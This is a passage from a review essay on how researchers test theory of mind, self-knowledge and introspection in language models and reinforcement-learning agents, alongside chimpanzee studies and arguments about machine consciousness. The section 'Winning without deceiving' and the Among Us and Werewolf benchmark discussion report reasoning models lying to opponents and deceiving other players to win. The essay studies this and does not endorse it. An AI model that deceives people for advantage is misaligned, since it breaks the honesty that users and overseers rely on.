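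The scoring is also a problem. A player who asks B will answer correctly and end up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. A player who passes gets one point if the object is still there, so passing earns p points on average, where p is the probability that nobody moved it. Asking is better only if

p < 0.5

and the rules don't say how often objects move. A model could fully understand that its information might be out of date and still be right to pass.

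Two of Ackerman's controls suggest that the scoring isn't the whole explanation. In one, he asked the models whether they knew for certain what the container held, with no points at stake. Six models averaged only 61.5%, and GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 got 52.5%. The same models averaged 95% when asked whether B knew. In the other control, he kept the scoring but replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, including a reminder that things can happen while A is out of the room. Six of the seven models then got 100% on self-knowledge, so they were evidently willing to give up points for information once reminded that they might need it.

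When they wrote out their reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task, and several recent models matched people on self-knowledge. The reasoning usually restated who had seen what, much like the list Ackerman supplied in his control. It also stopped the models from telling a teammate something the teammate already knew.

Models that called themselves "I" in their reasoning tended to do better on self-knowledge than those that wrote "you", but those that used "I" very heavily also tended to insist repeatedly that they knew the answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 called itself "you", decided that nothing could have changed because the text mentioned no change, and passed. In another, it wrote "I", realised that the others could have moved the object, and asked B. This is only a correlation. The pronoun may affect the reasoning, or a model that has already taken A's point of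 view may be more likely to write "I".

A third example shows the scoring problem. DeepSeek-R1 wrote "I" and noted that someone might have moved the brick. It calculated that asking would earn half a point, while a correct answer without asking would earn a full point, and it chose to pass. Ackerman counts this as a failure of self-modelling, but it looks more like a gamble that took the risk of error into account.

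To test whether models were tracking knowledge, Ackerman lengthened some scenarios. For models answering immediately, adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect, but adding changes in what players knew or believed lowered some scores on the tasks about others. This suggests that the models were following those changes, although a model that tracked only who was in the room might also do worse when players entered and left more often. Reasoning models showed a similar effect on the tasks about others but not on the self-knowledge task, which Ackerman takes as tentative evidence that they solve that task some other way.

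### Winning without deceiving

Reasoning also made the models more likely to lie. When an opponent correctly believed that the bag held an apple, some reasoning models gave up half a point to say that it held something else. The newest versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini (4.6, 5.4 and 3.1) lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that their character training may be responsible. If so, a model that never lies may still be able to work out when a lie would succeed.

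Games built around deception seem a more natural test. In Among Us, most players are crewmates who complete tasks around a spaceship, while one or more impostors secretly kill them. Players meet to discuss who the impostors are and vote to eject suspects. In the Carnegie Mellon University thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) turned the game into a benchmark called AmongUs-X and ran more than 8,700 games with models from 21 families. Players answer questions about their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. The benchmark uses their answers to calculate eight measures of how well they detect impostors, deceive others, influence them and base their claims on what happened.

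Ratings based on wins reflected how well crewmates detected impostors, but not how well impostors deceived them. An impostor can win without its lies having any effect, for other reasons such as killing quickly or the crewmates talking each other into ejecting an innocent player. Asking crewmates for their beliefs helps separate these cases. If they put the chance that Red is an impostor at 40% before Red speaks and 10% afterwards, Red's speech probably helped it win. If they put it at 10% all along, Red may have won without deceiving anyone.

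This method relies on the stated beliefs being meaningful. Mirakhor reports that they were well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of players given a 30% chance of being an impostor are impostors. But this calibration concerns a hidden fact of the game, and a crewmate can estimate well who the impostor is without representing what the impostor believes. Ackerman's controls also show that a model can state a belief correctly and then act as if it had not.

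*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of Among Us, cites earlier work in which reasoning models were often better at deceiving than at detecting deception, as measured by a rating called Deception Elo. If that rating is based on wins, as Elo ratings normally are, Mirakhor's result casts doubt on the finding about how well the models deceive.

Win rates are also noisy, so *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) measures beliefs separately in Werewolf, a similar game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves. One measure is the average suspicion of the true werewolves minus the average suspicion of everyone else. For example, a player whose suspicion is 50% and 40% for the two werewolves and averages 20% for the villagers scores 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. A player who suspects everyone equally scores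 zero, even if the village wins.

### Guessing against opponents "like you"

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) proposed an "AI Self-Awareness Index" based on a guessing game. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0, which perfectly rational players choose if they all expect each other to be rational. People usually stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

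Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, up to the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model played 50 times against each of three kinds of imaginary opponent: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you". Kim classed a model as self-aware if it guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans and no higher against models "like you" than against AI models in general. By this standard, 21 of the 28 were self-aware. Their median guesses were 20 against humans, 0 against other AI models and 0 against models like themselves.

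The 20-point gap is not evidence of self-awareness. A model could learn from its training text that people in this game usually guess in the twenties or thirties and that perfectly rational players guess 0. If it also associated AI with rationality, as a lot of writing does, it could produce the gap. A person with the same opinion of AI would also guess lower against AI models, without believing she was an AI.

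For two models, Kim's label depended on the model's guesses against humans. GPT-4.1 nano had a median guess of 0 against every kind of opponent, and Kim classed it as lacking self-awareness. OpenAI's o1 guessed 0 every time against both kinds of AI opponent, so the words "like you" made no difference, but Kim classed it as self-aware because it guessed about 20 against humans.

The comparison between the two AI conditions is more relevant to self-awareness. Of the 21 models, 13 had the same median guess in both. Across all 21, the medians were 1.15 points lower on average against models "like you", a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). But Kim's definition of self-awareness had already excluded models whose median rose, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which went from 3 to 15. Excluding them makes the average difference look larger and more consistent than it was.

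The effect may still be real, because 20 of the 21 models had a lower mean guess against models "like you". GPT-4.1's mean, for example, fell from 5.1 to 0.9. Kim interprets this as models ranking themselves above other AIs. A simpler explanation is that "like you" suggests that everyone will reason the same way, and a player who expects this has a reason to guess 0. One could test this by describing the opponents as "humans who all reason exactly alike", or as "economists", and checking whether guesses also fall. Kim acknowledges that the index relies on a single game, that its results may depend on the wording, and that models already guessing 0 can't go lower.

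### Noticing a planted concept

A more demanding test is whether a model has information about itself that nobody could learn from the text alone. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this privileged access and show that a test can easily fail to require it. In one earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels calculated from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that received only the input words did just as well, so the models may never have used their internal activity to make the predictions.

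Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the activity directly. He recorded a model's activity as it was about to talk about a word such as "bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference, v, represents the concept. While the model handled an unrelated prompt, he added this pattern to the activity h in one of its layers:

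h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. The prompt told the model that a researcher might have injected a "thought" and asked whether it detected one, and if so, what it was about. Nothing in the text revealed the answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models when Lindsey ran the tests in 2025, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never reported an injected thought. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

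Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B (2025) and Llama 3.1 405B (2024). They scored noticing an injection separately from naming the injected concept. The figures are percentages of coherent answers at the best layer in each case.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
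|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |

There were few control trials, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. Even so, both models clearly reported an injected thought more often when there was one than in control trials.

The models usually couldn't identify the injected concept. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21%. Correct answers came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less often if the injection had been in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect something unusual without identifying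 it, and that correct names come mainly from the injected pattern pushing the model's words towards the concept as it writes.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that a model retains information about which concept was injected. The study used nine concepts and stopped the injection early, and the model's later choices still carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of the log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits needed to identify it perfectly. The researchers accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that this shows only a lasting effect of the injection, which the model need not recognise as such.

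### Whether the anomaly is one's own

Lederman and Mahowald also ran a control in which they showed a model a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the other model. The conversation contained no evidence either way, but when they injected a concept into the model that was answering, it often said yes. For injections at many layers, it said yes as often as when the question was about itself. The model seems to have detected something unusual without identifying whether it was in itself or in the other model.

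For injections at some early layers, Qwen reported them in itself much more often than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They then noticed that the prompt asking about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its reports fell to a similar level. When both prompts were short, the difference shrank but often remained. They are now less confident in their original interpretation.

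Other questions also produced false reports. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the effect.

Singh and colleagues tested more directly what the models were detecting. They added trials in which they didn't alter the model's activity but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. Both models still failed to distinguish the two cases when the researchers added "manipulation of the prompt" as a third possible answer. A model's report of an injected thought can therefore be a response to something real without showing that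 a thought was injected.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged access isn't sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeded a threshold. Its report would depend on its internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own.

Research on the internals of one model gives this comparison some support. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection of injections in Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, to two groups of features. A late "gate" normally produces the answer "no", and earlier features that respond to the injection suppress it. The gate works reliably only after preference training, in which developers teach the model to favour some answers over others. Lindsey likewise found that models trained only to predict text gave many false alarms and did no better than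 chance overall. The ability therefore doesn't come from imitating human writing alone, although the later training may add little more than a tendency to answer "no" unless something overrides it.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Llama 70B detected injections with 75.2% accuracy without a background document and 37.9% with one that encouraged introspection. Qwen 32B was more accurate with the document.

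### One's own words and words put in one's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the ordinary distinction between self and other. Developers can write part of a model's reply for it, and the model then continues as if it had written those words. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. He then asked whether the answer was intentional, and the model usually replied that it was an accident.

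In some trials, Lindsey also injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model was then more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having said it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, didn't have this effect. So the model's judgement depended on whether its earlier activity matched the word.

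This resembles how Wu and Xiao's agents recognise their own messages by comparing the feedback with what they tried to send, but nobody trained Claude specifically to make the comparison. It is also less certain what Claude compares. Lindsey leaves open whether it consults a record of what it had planned to say or works out afresh which word would suit the sentence, using a reading of the sentence that the injection had altered. In either case, Claude can disown the word without considering who put it there or what that person wanted.

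## Understanding or task-specific strategy

### How a rule about behaviour can replace a belief

Long before anyone trained agents on a food competition, psychologists were arguing about whether chimpanzees use shortcuts. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, note that both sides accept that chimpanzees sort the behaviour of others into general categories. A chimpanzee that has seen several others purse their lips and bristle their hair can recognise a threat display and expect a charge. The two sides disagree about whether it also attributes mental states, such as seeing or knowing, to those others.

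Povinelli and Vonk argue that the usual experiments can't show whether a chimpanzee understands what a rival knows or only responds to the rival's behaviour. A chimpanzee can't observe a rival's knowledge, so it would have to infer it from something visible, such as the rival facing the food while someone hid it. But a chimpanzee that has noticed this can already predict that the rival will go for the food. Supposing that it also thinks "he saw it, so he knows where it is" adds an assumption without changing the prediction.

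Povinelli and Vonk think more controls don't help, and expect that "control will chase control" without end. In one experiment, a dominant chimpanzee watched food being hidden, and a different dominant then competed with a subordinate for it. A subordinate that tracks what others know should be bolder with the newcomer, but so should one that only remembers which animal was present and facing the food. If the experimenters move the food, the subordinate can use a slightly longer rule about where the dominant was facing when the food arrived at its present place.

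They also suggest why people find the mental explanation so natural. Humans and chimpanzees may have inherited the same system for predicting behaviour, and humans may later have added a second system for describing that behaviour in terms of minds. If so, people would see a theory of mind in chimpanzees whether or not chimpanzees had one. The same habit could lead someone to wrongly see a theory of mind in an agent that keeps away from a rival on a grid.

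Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, make a similar argument about neural networks. Training makes a network better at getting reward by whatever method works, and the easiest method may not be the one the researchers had in mind. For example, an agent in a repeated game of cooperation might seem to predict its partner's intentions when it is only copying the partner's last move (tit-for-tat). Three agents that have to spread out over three landmarks might each choose a landmark based on the starting positions, without working out where the others intend to go. In Labash and colleagues' task, an agent needs only the dominant's position and direction and the food's position. Aru and colleagues suggest that agents might have used these strategies but don't claim that they did.

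They also point out that nobody thinks children learn theory of mind by taking the Sally-Anne test over and over. A child takes the test after years among other people, and the experimenter uses it to measure what the child learned elsewhere. A reinforcement-learning agent often practises the test task itself for millions of steps. A high score then shows that the agent learned the task, which it could have done in several ways.

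### When one inner variable is simpler than many rules

The psychologist Andrew Whiten replies to the sceptics that a single inner variable can replace a long list of rules. Suppose there are n visible signs that a rival knows about some food, and m decisions that should depend on whether the rival knows. An animal that links every sign to every decision needs n × m links. If each sign instead feeds into one variable, "the rival knows", and every decision depends on that variable, the animal needs only n + m links. With four signs and five decisions, it needs 9 links instead of 20.

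With one sign and one decision, however, the rule needs one link and the variable needs two. The variable needs fewer links only if

(n − 1)(m − 1) > 1

so the two methods are level at two signs and two decisions, and beyond that the variable gains quickly. This makes the sceptical argument strongest for narrow tasks. The agents of Labash and colleagues had one kind of sign and one decision to make, so a rule was the cheaper solution. It also supports Aru and colleagues' main recommendation, which is to train agents in open-ended environments with a great variety of tasks. They don't expect theory of mind to appear there automatically. Agents may also need built-in tendencies, such as the attention newborn babies pay to faces, and perhaps language.

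Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees have inner variables, but ask what those variables stand for. One could stand for "the rival was facing the food", which covers many postures and angles without being about the rival's mind. This explanation works well when all the signs are of one kind, but less well when a rival can learn about the food by seeing someone hide it, hearing it drop into a metal bowl, or finding crumbs beside a box. These events look and sound nothing alike, but after each of them the rival knows where the food is. A variable that responds to all of them would be hard to describe without mentioning knowledge.

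Finding a simpler explanation also doesn't show that it is true. The philosopher Kristin Andrews writes in *Explaining without language* that alternative explanations alone are no evidence that chimpanzees can't read minds. Likewise, Aru and colleagues' list of shortcuts alone is no evidence that agents use them. To test whether an agent uses a particular shortcut, researchers need a case in which that shortcut and the more general ability lead to different choices.

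People use shortcuts too. Aru and colleagues cite evidence that adults who are busy with another task rely on habits and general knowledge to judge what others think. Many psychologists therefore distinguish a fast, inflexible system for following other people's perspectives from a slower, flexible one that develops later. The fast system might record only where each person last encountered each object. This is enough to predict that Sally will go to the basket, but not to predict a mistake about what an object is. If Sally saw a ball from its red side and later from its blue side, she might think there were two balls, which a record of one ball's last known place couldn't represent. An agent with only the fast system would have something in common with people, but it would lack the ability that most claims about theory of mind are about.

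Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does, have a different reply. They count a state as a belief if it has the right causes, combines with other states in the right way, and leads to the right behaviour. Suppose a state in an agent's network appears whenever a rival gets information by any route, stays the same when the food moves out of the rival's view, and combines with information about the rival's goals to predict where the rival will go. A functionalist would say that the agent represents the rival's belief and that nothing more is required. This is a high standard, though. A number that depends only on which way a dominant is facing, and affects only whether the agent walks to the food, has very few of the causes and effects of a belief.

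The last reply applies only to artificial agents. Aru and colleagues recommend finding the part of a network that seems to represent another agent's mind and removing it. If the agent still solves the task, it probably didn't need that part and may have been using a shortcut. If the agent fails, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent that follows a rule about the dominant agent's direction would also fail if it lost its record of that direction.

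A researcher could learn more by switching the variable to "the rival knows" without changing the visible signs, in a scene where the rival has been behind a wall throughout. Povinelli and Vonk's difficulty is that a mental state and its visible sign always occur together, and this experiment would separate them. If the agent then changed its route, its choice of box and what it told a teammate, the variable would be serving the general role that Whiten had in mind. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed cooking agents but did not take this step. Rewarding accurate estimates of belief, as Oguntola and colleagues did, doesn't avoid the problem, because an agent can calculate the estimate from the same visible signs.

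### Two strategies in a food competition

Suppose an agent competes for food with a stronger rival and gets hurt if they both go for the same piece. It should then take only food that the rival won't go for. One strategy is to leave the food if nothing blocks a straight line from the rival's eyes to it, and take it otherwise. The other is to track what the rival knows and leave only the food the rival knows about. In every case in the table, the rival is present when the agent chooses, and the boxes are opaque.

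| Situation | "Avoid food in the rival's line of sight" | "Track what the rival knows" | Longer rule that matches the second strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival watches someone put food in a closed box | Take it | Leave it | Avoid food if the rival was facing its present place when it arrived there |
| The same, but someone moves the food to another box while the rival is away | Take it | Take it | The same rule |
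| The food has been behind a glass barrier since before the rival arrived | Take it | Leave it | Ignore glass when drawing the line |
| The food is in the open, but the rival has worn a blindfold since before it arrived | Leave it | Take it | Treat cloth over the eyes as a wall |

The moved-food case alone doesn't separate the strategies, since both lead the agent to take the food. The first strategy does so only because the box hides the food. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the first two rows, where only the agent that tracks knowledge changes its choice. The glass barrier and the blindfold each separate the strategies in a single trial.

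The last column shows why sceptics remain unconvinced, because a longer rule can always be added. Someone who already knows the right answer can easily write the rule about cloth, but an agent has to inherit or learn it. Nobody knows which rules a chimpanzee inherited or learned in the forest. With an artificial agent, the researcher has a record of everything it experienced in training. If no blindfold ever appeared there, the agent can't have learned a rule about blindfolds, and a sensible choice in the last row would be evidence of something more general.

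But an agent that tracks knowledge might also fail a test with blindfolded rivals. If it had never come across a blindfold, it wouldn't know that one stops a rival from seeing. It could find out by watching how blindfolded rivals behave, but from the same observations it could also learn a rule that predicts their behaviour without tracking what they know. It needs to learn what a blindfold does without seeing anyone else wear one, which it can do by putting one on itself.

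### The goggles test

In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) proposed the goggles test to find out whether apes use their own experience to judge what others can see. The animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for rim colour. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg for food from either. An animal that uses its own experience should beg from the person who can see it. The visor test that Penn and Povinelli described is a later version.

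Povinelli and Vonk recommended a similar test with a red and a blue bucket. The sign that distinguishes the two objects must be arbitrary, like a colour, and the animal must never have seen anyone else use them. Ordinary experience with an object isn't enough. In earlier experiments, chimpanzees tried buckets and blindfolds and then begged from two people, only one of whom could see. They showed no preference for that person. Povinelli and Vonk write that even if they had, they could have learned it by watching how people behave with their faces covered.

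Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, ran two versions with chimpanzees. In the first, 25 chimpanzees tried looking through a mask that was either opaque or see-through. The see-through mask also looked opaque from a distance. The experimenter then held up a mask and turned her head to one side. The chimpanzees looked in the same direction in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. In a similar test with blindfolds, 18-month-old infants had followed the adult's gaze more often if they had been able to see through their own blindfold.

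In the second version, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while an experimenter sat opposite and pulled the food away if she saw a hand reaching for it. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid of fine black mesh, which the chimpanzees had seen through when it was open. Once closed, both lids looked opaque to them, but the experimenter could still see through the mesh. The chimpanzees chose the opaque lid in about 56% of trials, which is on average 13 or 14 of the 24 trials each had, compared with 12 expected from guessing. The group's result was significantly above chance (p = 0.036), but no chimpanzee scored clearly above chance in both this condition and the one with a plainly transparent lid.

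Karg and colleagues checked that the chimpanzees had no general preference for the opaque box by having the experimenter leave the room. However, they ran this control only with the opaque and transparent lids, so they didn't test whether chimpanzees also prefer an opaque lid to a mesh one when nobody is watching.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), combined the goggles test with a false-belief test. They showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a cloth barrier for about five minutes. About half of the apes saw an opaque barrier, and the others saw one that looked identical from a distance but was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched the same video, in which a character in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. After the man goes behind the barrier, the character moves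 the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man then comes back and reaches towards the midpoint between the boxes for six seconds.

If the barrier was opaque, the man should still believe that the object is in the first box. An eye tracker recorded how long each ape looked at the first box (T) and at the second (D), and the researchers calculated

(T − D) / (T + D)

For instance, an ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score 0.33. Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box (p = 0.019), and the others showed no preference. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033).

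The evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during those six seconds, and the two groups did not differ significantly in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). Dogs do not pass this kind of test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

Some philosophers think that even a clear success could come from a rule. An ape might learn from its own experience that the mesh doesn't block a straight line, then apply the ordinary rule that others search in the last place to which they had a clear line. It would need no idea of what seeing is like. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that the test Povinelli and Vonk proposed is open to the same criticism they make of other tests. She would rather let animals look for explanations of odd behaviour than ask them to predict what someone will do.

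Kano and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out the line-of-sight explanation, but reply that an ape using such a rule would still be learning how a barrier affects itself and applying this to someone else. This reply seems strong, because the rule now includes another individual's viewpoint, a memory of what was once in view from there, and an expectation that the individual will act on outdated information. A functionalist could reasonably call that a simple concept of seeing, though it doesn't include any inner experience.

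The test requires both the self-other distinction and theory of mind, and each alone leads to a different mistake. While the video plays, the ape can see that the object is gone. An ape that doesn't separate its own view from the man's would attribute this knowledge to him, whichever barrier it had experienced. An ape that separates the two views but can't apply its own experience to anyone else would have no reason to treat the barriers differently. To succeed, the ape must attribute to the man what it saw earlier from behind the barrier, not what it sees now.

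Michelson and colleagues listed both of Karg and colleagues' experiments among their candidate tests for artificial agents. They also asked how a program could be expected to handle a new material such as translucent glass, and suggested training some agents with it and others without. Their later player sometimes had its own view blocked, but it doesn't meet Povinelli and Vonk's second condition because it also trained with opponents whose view was blocked. *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024) discusses the related idea of a deep-learning model that learns to estimate mental states by observing itself.

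A version for reinforcement-learning agents could use two coloured barriers, one opaque and one see-through from close up. The program would choose new colours in every episode so that the agent could not learn that red means opaque. During training, the agent would walk behind coloured barriers only when alone, and would meet rivals only in rooms with ordinary walls and doors. In the test, it would look out from behind each barrier, then watch a rival go behind one while someone moved the food. An agent that treated the barriers alike would choose correctly in half of the trials, provided the rival used each barrier equally often.

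Training must keep the agent's own experience with the coloured barriers separate from its encounters with rivals. If the agent earned rewards with rivals behind those barriers, it could learn that a rival goes to the old box whenever the agent itself saw nothing from behind the same barrier. It would then be using its own experience to predict the rival, but only because training had rewarded that link.

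### A formal definition of machine theory of mind

Researchers disagree about which tests matter partly because they have no common definition of the ability. Cuzzolin proposed one in June 2026. It describes theory of mind as a process for learning models of other agents:

f : A × E → M

Here A is the set of possible agents, E is the set of possible surroundings, and M is a set of models. For a given agent in given surroundings, the process f produces a model m, which is itself a function:

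m : E → O

The model takes in the current situation and produces "insights" about the agent, such as what it intends, what it will do next or how it feels. In a second version of the definition, which Cuzzolin considers more elegant, f depends only on the agent or its class, and the surroundings enter only through m. In both versions, f changes over time as the observer learns.

ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues' network for predicting how agents behave in mazes, fits the second version well. The part that summarises an agent's character from its past episodes is f, and the rest of the network, given that summary, is m. If an agent went to the blue object in four past episodes, the resulting m will predict that it goes to the blue object in a new maze.

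Cuzzolin adds eight principles, which he bases on research in psychology, neuroscience and AI. ToMnet meets few of them.

| Principle | ToMnet |
|---|---|
| Keep updating the model from experience | Partly: the description of an agent changes with new episodes, but training ends |
| With no evidence about an agent, start from one's own way of thinking | No: it has no behaviour of its own |
| Learn from both watching and interacting | Only from watching |
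| Combine simulation with testing hypotheses | No |
| Seek new evidence when the situation is ambiguous | No |
| Handle beliefs about beliefs | No |
| Produce several kinds of insight | Yes |
| Represent uncertainty | Partly: it gives probabilities |

The definition doesn't help decide whether an agent understands minds or follows a rule, because it describes only inputs and outputs, not the process that connects them. A rule can therefore satisfy it. For example, the short formula that solves the task of Labash and colleagues qualifies as m because it takes in the situation and produces an insight about the dominant agent. Cuzzolin says that theory of mind should also explain behaviour, which distinguishes it from pattern recognition, but the definition's formulas don't require this.

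The principles do constrain what happens in between, and Cuzzolin uses them to assess existing methods. He says reinforcement learning is naturally suited to continual updating but doesn't quite meet the second principle because it is "entirely externally-focused". This is too sweeping, because the SOM agent of Raileanu and colleagues uses reinforcement learning and infers a partner's goal by running its own policy from the partner's position.

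### From mental states to experience

An agent that passed the goggles test would have a record of what it could and couldn't see, and would use that record to predict someone else. This would be self-knowledge in a functional sense, but it wouldn't settle whether the agent is conscious, in the sense that it feels like something to be that agent. Some philosophers would reject even the claim of self-knowledge, because they would deny that the agent has any mental states.

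An article from The Conversation, republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), argues that current AI agents have no mental states, and therefore no conscious ones, although some future form of artificial life might have them. It draws on the 19th-century philosopher Franz Brentano's view that mental states are always about something. In its account, perceiving or thinking about a thing means trying to pick it out, which is done for a goal. A thermostat regulates temperature without having the goal of doing so. Similarly, people set an AI agent's goals, and any sub-goals it develops have no meaning apart from the goals people set. Living things generate their own goals, the article says, because their mental activity grows out of the effort to keep themselves alive.

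This argument applies directly to reinforcement-learning agents because their designers write the reward. If the argument is correct, an agent that competes for food may calculate what its rival knows, but it has no beliefs about its rival or anything else.

Two steps in the argument are open to doubt. The first relies on Brentano's view, which doesn't imply that every mental state serves a goal. A tune stuck in someone's head is about something, or at least of something, but the person may have no goal in thinking of it and may want it to stop. The second is the claim that a goal must originate in the system that has it. People's hunger is their own even though evolution gave it to them and they didn't choose it. A functionalist would say that a goal belongs to an agent, wherever it came from, if it guides what the agent does, combines with its beliefs and persists when circumstances change.

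The article's likely answer is that hunger helps maintain the body that feels it, whereas food on a grid does nothing for the computer running the program. This difference is real, but a further argument is needed to show that it determines whether an agent has mental states, since a robot that recharged its own battery would also maintain itself to a small degree.

A similar disagreement divides theories of consciousness. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2026) describes computational functionalism as the view that the right organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Biological naturalists such as Anil Seth and John Searle tie consciousness to the processes of living bodies. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano gives a different reason for doubting that digital computers could be conscious.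 One can pause and resume a program without affecting the result, but he thinks experience unfolds continuously in time.

Dror and colleagues look for conditions that a non-biological system could meet. They propose that a subject must maintain a boundary between itself and its surroundings and continually fit new input into its own history. Its point of view would then be based on the difference between changes in itself and changes in its environment. On this account, the self-other distinction, or at least the distinction between self and world, plays a part in consciousness. Many simple programs would meet a loose version of these conditions. A recurrent agent that has located its own paddle combines every new input with a record of the past, and few people would think that it feels anything. Dror and colleagues say that sensitivity to the past is not sufficient, so whether such an agent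 meets their conditions depends largely on how strictly one defines the boundary.

No behavioural test can settle which of these views is right. Suppose an agent passes a false-belief test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is conscious change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if conscious) / P(pass if not conscious)

A functionalist and a biological naturalist can read the same program and agree on what it will do in every situation. If it passes a test 97% of the time, both expect that rate whether or not the program is conscious, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds that it is conscious. Disputes over which behaviour rule an agent follows are different, because a test with a glass barrier or a blindfold can distinguish two strategies that lead to different choices.

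Passing the test isn't the only evidence we have about other people, because they also have brains and bodies like ours. Dror and colleagues note that scientists can extend conclusions about consciousness fairly easily to animals whose brains resemble human ones, but with much more difficulty to distant relatives. Artificial agents resemble humans even less. If a language model was trained on human descriptions of experience, we would expect that training to produce even detailed reports of feeling something.

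Looking inside the network helps only as far as one trusts a theory about what to look for. Dror and colleagues describe lists of indicators that Patrick Butlin and others drew from leading theories of consciousness. Each indicator shifts the probability that a system is conscious without settling the question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that feedback loops in a network are enough for consciousness, as one theory holds, and believes that a food-competition agent would not be conscious under any other theory. If she learns that the agent's network has such loops, she should put the probability that it is conscious at 30%. A perfect score on every false-belief test would not raise that figure, because such a score is compatible with both the theory and its rivals.
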